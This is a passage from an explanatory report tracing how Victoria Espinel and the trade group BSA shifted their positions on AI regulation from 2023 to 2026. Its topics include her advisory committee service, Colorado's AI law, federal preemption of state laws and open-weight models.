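The sharpest criticism from inside the committee is a separate statement in the Year 1 report. Haven signed it with Liz O'Sullivan, who ran one of the start-ups in Espinel's working group; Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO institute; and Frank Pasquale, a law professor. Data & Society's *Member Perspective* republished it. The four were pleased with many of the recommendations, but they wanted the committee to start from people's rights and wrote that the US should put civil and human rights "over corporate concerns". They called on Congress to pass laws, beginning with basic data privacy, and wanted public interest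 audits, ways for people to get redress, and protection for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire.

Two of the four had served in Espinel's own group, so she heard these views directly. Their statement shows that the agreed text left out things that labour and civil society members considered essential. Some of these, such as outside audits, were also missing from Espinel's later proposal to Congress. The statement doesn't accuse her or anyone else of a conflict of interest.

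Members who mentioned the committee when speaking for themselves had to make clear that they weren't speaking for it. Espinel told Congress that she was testifying only as BSA's chief executive. That kept the committee's name off BSA's proposals, but she was advising the President to promote the NIST framework while BSA was asking for a law that companies could comply with by using that framework. None of this suggests that she broke a rule. The overlap was public from the day she was appointed, and the government knew whom she worked for when it chose her.

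### The end of Espinel's term, and the committee since

Espinel's term was due to end in April 2025, but she may have stayed longer because members could get a second term. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) mentions this option for the four people who joined in September 2024. NIST no longer publishes the names of current members, so the public record doesn't show whether she stayed.

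Espinel was still a member when the committee voted on ten priorities for the new Trump administration in early 2025. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) describes the priorities, which included a national campaign to teach people about AI, a task force on AI for small businesses, and more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute. The committee planned to send the finished document to the White House through NIST and the Commerce Secretary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations for the new admin* (2025). Neither article mentions Espinel. She could have taken part, but there is no public evidence that she did.

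The committee has been quiet since then. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated on 22 July 2026, shows no scheduled meetings. NIST still invites nominations there and says members may have to advise on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) links to archived copies of the committee's older work, including the Year 1 report.

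The four members who joined in 2024 are officially appointed until September 2027. One of them is Aneesh Chopra, who co-wrote the White House's 2012 statement on SOPA with Espinel.

In March 2026 President Trump named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Reuters (2026) reported would weigh in on AI policy. That council is separate from NAIAC, whose instructions under the 2020 Act are still in force.

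## How have Espinel's positions on AI regulation developed since 2023?

Espinel still wants a federal AI law, but she and BSA now talk about it differently. In 2023 she emphasized mandatory impact assessments. Since early 2025 her statements have mostly been about getting businesses and governments to use AI. Since January 2026 BSA has also asked Congress to override state AI laws, but only on issues where Congress passes its own rule. Many of these statements come from BSA's staff, especially Craig Albright, its head of US government relations, so they show the position Espinel was defending but not always in her own words.

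### Colorado passes something close to Espinel's law

In February 2024, Axios (2024) reported that BSA was asking Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk AI, and that its staff had been meeting members of the House and Senate commerce committees. The article described a federal law that year as unlikely and predicted that states would continue to pursue their own AI legislation.

In May 2024, Colorado's legislature passed SB 205, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as the first US law to put broad duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI. BSA (2024) said the bill "rightly focuses on high-risk uses of AI" and praised its impact assessments and risk management programmes, two of the three things Espinel had asked Congress for. BSA complained that parts of the bill ignored companies' different roles.

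According to *BSA's Meghan Pensyl on AI Legislation in CT and CO* (Culhane, 2024), BSA's policy director also disliked a duty to tell the state attorney general when a system had caused discrimination or was likely to. That duty would have supplied some of the outside scrutiny that Espinel's 2023 proposal lacked.

BSA was still friendlier to the bill than some of its allies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the governor to veto it, arguing that legislators had rushed and had never worked out which gaps in existing law needed filling. In *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a September presentation to a state task force, BSA again approved of the law's focus on high-risk uses.

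The law never took effect in that form. During a special session in August 2025, BSA opposed an amendment that it said would extend the rules beyond AI to many other technologies. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

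"Materially influence" is broader than "determine", the word in Espinel's 2023 proposal, so a lender could not easily avoid the Colorado rule by pointing out that a loan officer made the final decision. According to Holland & Knight, the new law also voids contract clauses that protect a company from paying for its own discriminatory use of these tools. The firm advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

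BSA (2026) had said ten days before the signing that the replacement bill raised "significant concerns". But in 2024 it publicly praised SB 205 the day after the Chamber asked for a veto, which is decent evidence that its support for regulation extends to state legislation.

### In 2025, adoption comes first

In its policy agenda at the start of 2025, BSA called for clear privacy and AI laws and for "one set of national rules" to help businesses adopt technology. Espinel wrote a BSA post welcoming the second Trump administration as "keenly aware of the importance of the moment".

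In April she sounded less hopeful about Congress. Murph (2025), in *BSA CEO Victoria Espinel Warns Against Conflicting Federal AI Regulations*, quotes her telling a legal conference that Congress should have a role but "is not where the action is". She had no doubt that regulation was coming, but she worried about how many different kinds businesses would end up with. The word "federal" in the headline is a bit odd, because the law she mentioned was Colorado's. She also advised companies to set up AI governance committees with members from several departments, much as BSA's 2021 framework had.

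The White House published its AI Action Plan, the administration's programme for keeping the US ahead in AI, that July. Espinel welcomed it in *BSA CEO Victoria Espinel Supports AI Action Plan's Goal* (Mitchell, 2025). She praised its plans for AI skills, energy supply and faster government purchasing. She also liked the role it gave NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, in developing standards and tests. She said policymakers who care about competitiveness "must focus on AI adoption".

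A month later BSA (2025) compared its own agenda with the Action Plan in a table of eight subjects and reported that the two agreed on the main themes. Below the table it repeated its "longstanding call" for federal AI and privacy laws. It also asked for a more careful approach to export controls, which it feared could hurt American companies abroad. BSA still wanted a law, but it gave the request much less prominence than in 2023, when Espinel wrote that governments must establish strong laws "first".

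In September BSA organised a campaign in which the heads of eight companies, including Autodesk, Cisco and Siemens, argued for adopting AI. *BSA Member Company CEOs Speak Out on AI Adoption* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Espinel calling adoption "imperative for governments and every industry sector". It is hard to learn much about regulation from this campaign, in which companies that sell AI software encouraged other organisations to use it.

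Her letter of 16 October on the annual defence bill was more practical. *BSA CEO Victoria Espinel Highlights AI Priorities* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Espinel welcomed bipartisan support for using commercial technology in the Defense Department. She asked Congress to change several sections, including those on software security and on restrictions aimed at "countries of concern". The letter continues BSA's older work of helping its members sell software to the government.

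### What BSA wants to do about state laws

Congress can handle preemption of state laws in very different ways. If it required yearly bias tests for loan-scoring software, for example, it could let Colorado add stricter requirements or make the federal test the only one. It could also set no federal test and still bar states from regulating such software for several years. This last option, called a moratorium, has caused the most anger.

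In June 2025 the Senate was considering a moratorium of up to 10 years, tied to federal broadband money. In a statement published by BSA (2025), Albright said that the pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws, and that BSA supported clear national standards. The statement is sympathetic but does not endorse the moratorium. The National Association of Manufacturers was much more openly supportive. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of supportive quotes, it commended the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, for trying to prevent a "fifty-state patchwork".

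The moratorium failed, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws and have officials draft a national proposal. The next month, in BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026), Albright proposed that a federal rule on a specific AI issue should override state laws on that issue only. States could still protect consumers, fight fraud and improve workplace protections.

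Albright's example was safety rules for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to carry out safety assessments, publish safety documents and report incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. Albright suggested replacing the state rules with a federal requirement that developers write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it.

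Espinel adopted this position herself on 20 March 2026, when the White House released its proposal for a national AI law. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the proposal asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome, while keeping certain general state laws. In a statement published by BSA (2026), Espinel welcomed the proposal but urged "Preemption with Precision", with "appropriate state-level flexibility". She also welcomed its support for giving AI developers fair access to training data, which is striking because she was the government's first copyright czar.

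BSA backs a federal standard that overrides matching state rules. Its statement on the moratorium was friendly, but the principle it later adopted would rule out a moratorium without federal rules.

### Is one national rule a good idea?

The best argument for a single rule is that differing state laws burden the businesses that use AI. A company with staff in 20 states might have to follow 20 definitions of a high-risk hiring tool, and a small company might give up on the tool. Aaron Cooper, BSA's head of global policy, argued that 50 different laws would make AI adopters less competitive (Hilu, 2025, *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Calls for Federal AI Framework*). Another argument is that the state laws on frontier models address dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, and it would be strange for California to set national security policy.

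R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), by contrast, asked for temporary preemption of certain state laws while Congress develops a lasting framework.

An obvious objection is that people would lose protection now, while Congress might never pass the framework. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats all opposed a House draft in June 2026. That draft did contain federal rules, including twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought even this did too little about the dangers of advanced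 AI.

Just Security, a law and policy publication, raises a different problem with the White House proposal, which would limit state rules on using AI for anything that would be legal without AI. Setting prices is legal, but competitors who feed their private data into one pricing algorithm can coordinate much faster than existing antitrust law was written to handle. Offering emotional support is also legal, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make people dependent on it. States would struggle to address either problem under the proposal.

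BSA's version handles the first objection fairly well, because states lose power only where Congress has acted. It does less to address weak federal rules. Albright's post also suggested "voluntary disclosure expectations" that would protect companies that comply from state transparency duties. A voluntary federal rule could then displace a compulsory state one, though presumably only for companies that complied with it.

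How much state law precise preemption overrides also depends on how broadly Congress defines an "issue". In July 2026, BSA wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee that a national framework should cover both the development and the use of AI, and override "corresponding state obligations" (BSA, 2026). If a federal law covered nearly every issue, even precise preemption would override nearly all state obligations.

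The patchwork of state laws is also partly a prediction. BSA called it a worst-case scenario in 2025, and Albright's own post notes that New York was about to amend its frontier law to bring it closer to California's. States can copy each other's laws without being required to. Colorado is better evidence for BSA's argument, because the state replaced its main AI law before companies had to comply with it.

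By September 2026 senators were discussing stricter terms for AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The power to block a model goes well beyond the safety frameworks and disclosures that Albright had suggested in January.

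### Open-weight models and digital sovereignty

In August 2026 Espinel defended open-weight models in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can download, run and modify these models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. She argued that open-weight models lower costs, reduce dependence on any one supplier, and let security teams inspect a model and run it on their own machines. Microsoft (2026), a BSA member, published an industry letter that month making a similar case for a strong open ecosystem in the US.

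Espinel asked the government to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. She also wanted federal agencies to stay neutral between open and proprietary models when buying software, and the law to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", so that duties depend on how an organisation uses a model rather than how the developer made it available.

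This last point seems too simple. A company can switch off a customer's access to a proprietary model, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of those people will remove the safeguards. Espinel acknowledged that criminals can misuse both kinds of model, but she didn't discuss this difference. BSA's own proposals sometimes depend on it. The July letter lists the theft of a frontier model's weights as something companies might reasonably have to report. In October, BSA's *AI, Sovereignty, and Security* (Krishnamoorthy and Young, 2026) suggested a voluntary phased release of frontier cybersecurity systems so that trusted defenders get them before attackers do, which isn't possible for a model that is already free to download.

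Espinel also wrote that agencies "should not foreclose solutions built on open models". Her post doesn't mention China or any other foreign country, so it's unclear whether she would accept an exception for models from a rival power. She said that policy should focus on supply chain security, and a model's origin could matter for that.

Espinel's position on digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on, hints at how she might view banning open models solely because of their country of origin. In June 2026, BSA told the European Union to judge suppliers by their security and accountability, not by where they come from. BSA (2026) added that Europe's influence had never depended on "closing itself off". Applied consistently, that principle would count against such bans. But in her own post on digital sovereignty, Espinel objected to restrictions on choice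 "even among allies", which leaves room to treat rivals differently.

BSA has a stake in the European debate because many of its members are American companies that sell to European governments. It also represents European firms such as SAP and Siemens, so the complaint isn't purely American. The opposing argument is that dependence is itself a political problem. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026) point out in *Time for governments to work towards digital sovereignty* that most countries rely on American companies to deliver core government services. They propose that governments put standard protective terms in their contracts, which BSA could accept more easily than a rule about suppliers' nationality.

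### Did Espinel change her mind?

The July 2026 letter is the best document to compare with her 2023 testimony because both describe to Congress what an AI law should contain. Shaundra Watson, a senior policy director, signed the letter for BSA.

| | Espinel's testimony, 2023 | BSA's letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly impact assessments for high-risk uses | Required | Not mentioned |
| Public certification | Required | Not mentioned |
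| Different duties for different companies | Yes | Yes, with a new category for "integrators", who modify systems |
| Regulators' access to company documents | During an appropriate investigation | Where there may have been a violation; no routine reporting |
| State AI laws | No request to override them | Override corresponding duties |
| Frontier models | Barely covered | Narrow rules on weapons and advanced cyberattacks |

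The strongest evidence of a real change is that BSA's letter listing seven priorities for an AI law omits impact assessments, which were the centre of its policy from 2021 to 2024. The letter was long enough to include them, since it contains a fairly detailed argument against visible labels on AI-generated images. But it still describes decisions about "important life opportunities" as riskier than ordinary office uses, so BSA hasn't renounced the idea behind the assessments.

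A simpler explanation is that BSA adjusts its requests to whoever is in power. Its 2025 agenda resembles Espinel's testimony in 2017, during the first Trump administration. In both, BSA asked for open government data, research money, worker training and free movement of data across borders. In 2025 it even returned to the OPEN Government Data Act, which had since become law. Espinel called for compulsory assessments mainly under President Biden. This doesn't make her insincere, because a lobbyist's job is to pursue requests that might be granted. But it suggests that BSA valued a law on high-risk AI less than its 2023 testimony implied.

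A constant interest in uniform rules better explains Espinel's position on state laws. She wanted "nationwide rules" in 2023, and BSA said in 2024 that national laws were the best way to build trust. There was little state AI law to override then, but once Colorado, California and New York had passed AI laws, asking for uniform rules meant asking for preemption. The call for preemption therefore needn't reflect a change of view, but an interest in uniform rules can't explain why the assessments disappeared.

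OpenAI and the AI developer Cohere are on BSA's 2026 member list but were not on the 2023 one. Their membership may be part of why BSA now has detailed views on frontier models, but BSA would probably have needed a position anyway, because Congress and the states have also taken up the subject.

The changes seem to be mostly in Espinel's priorities. In her November 2026 message to the newly elected Congress, posted by BSA, she promises to work on practical policies that "build trust" and spread the benefits of AI to companies and their staff. She could have written this in 2023. It would be more informative to see whether BSA again asks for impact assessments in the new Congress.
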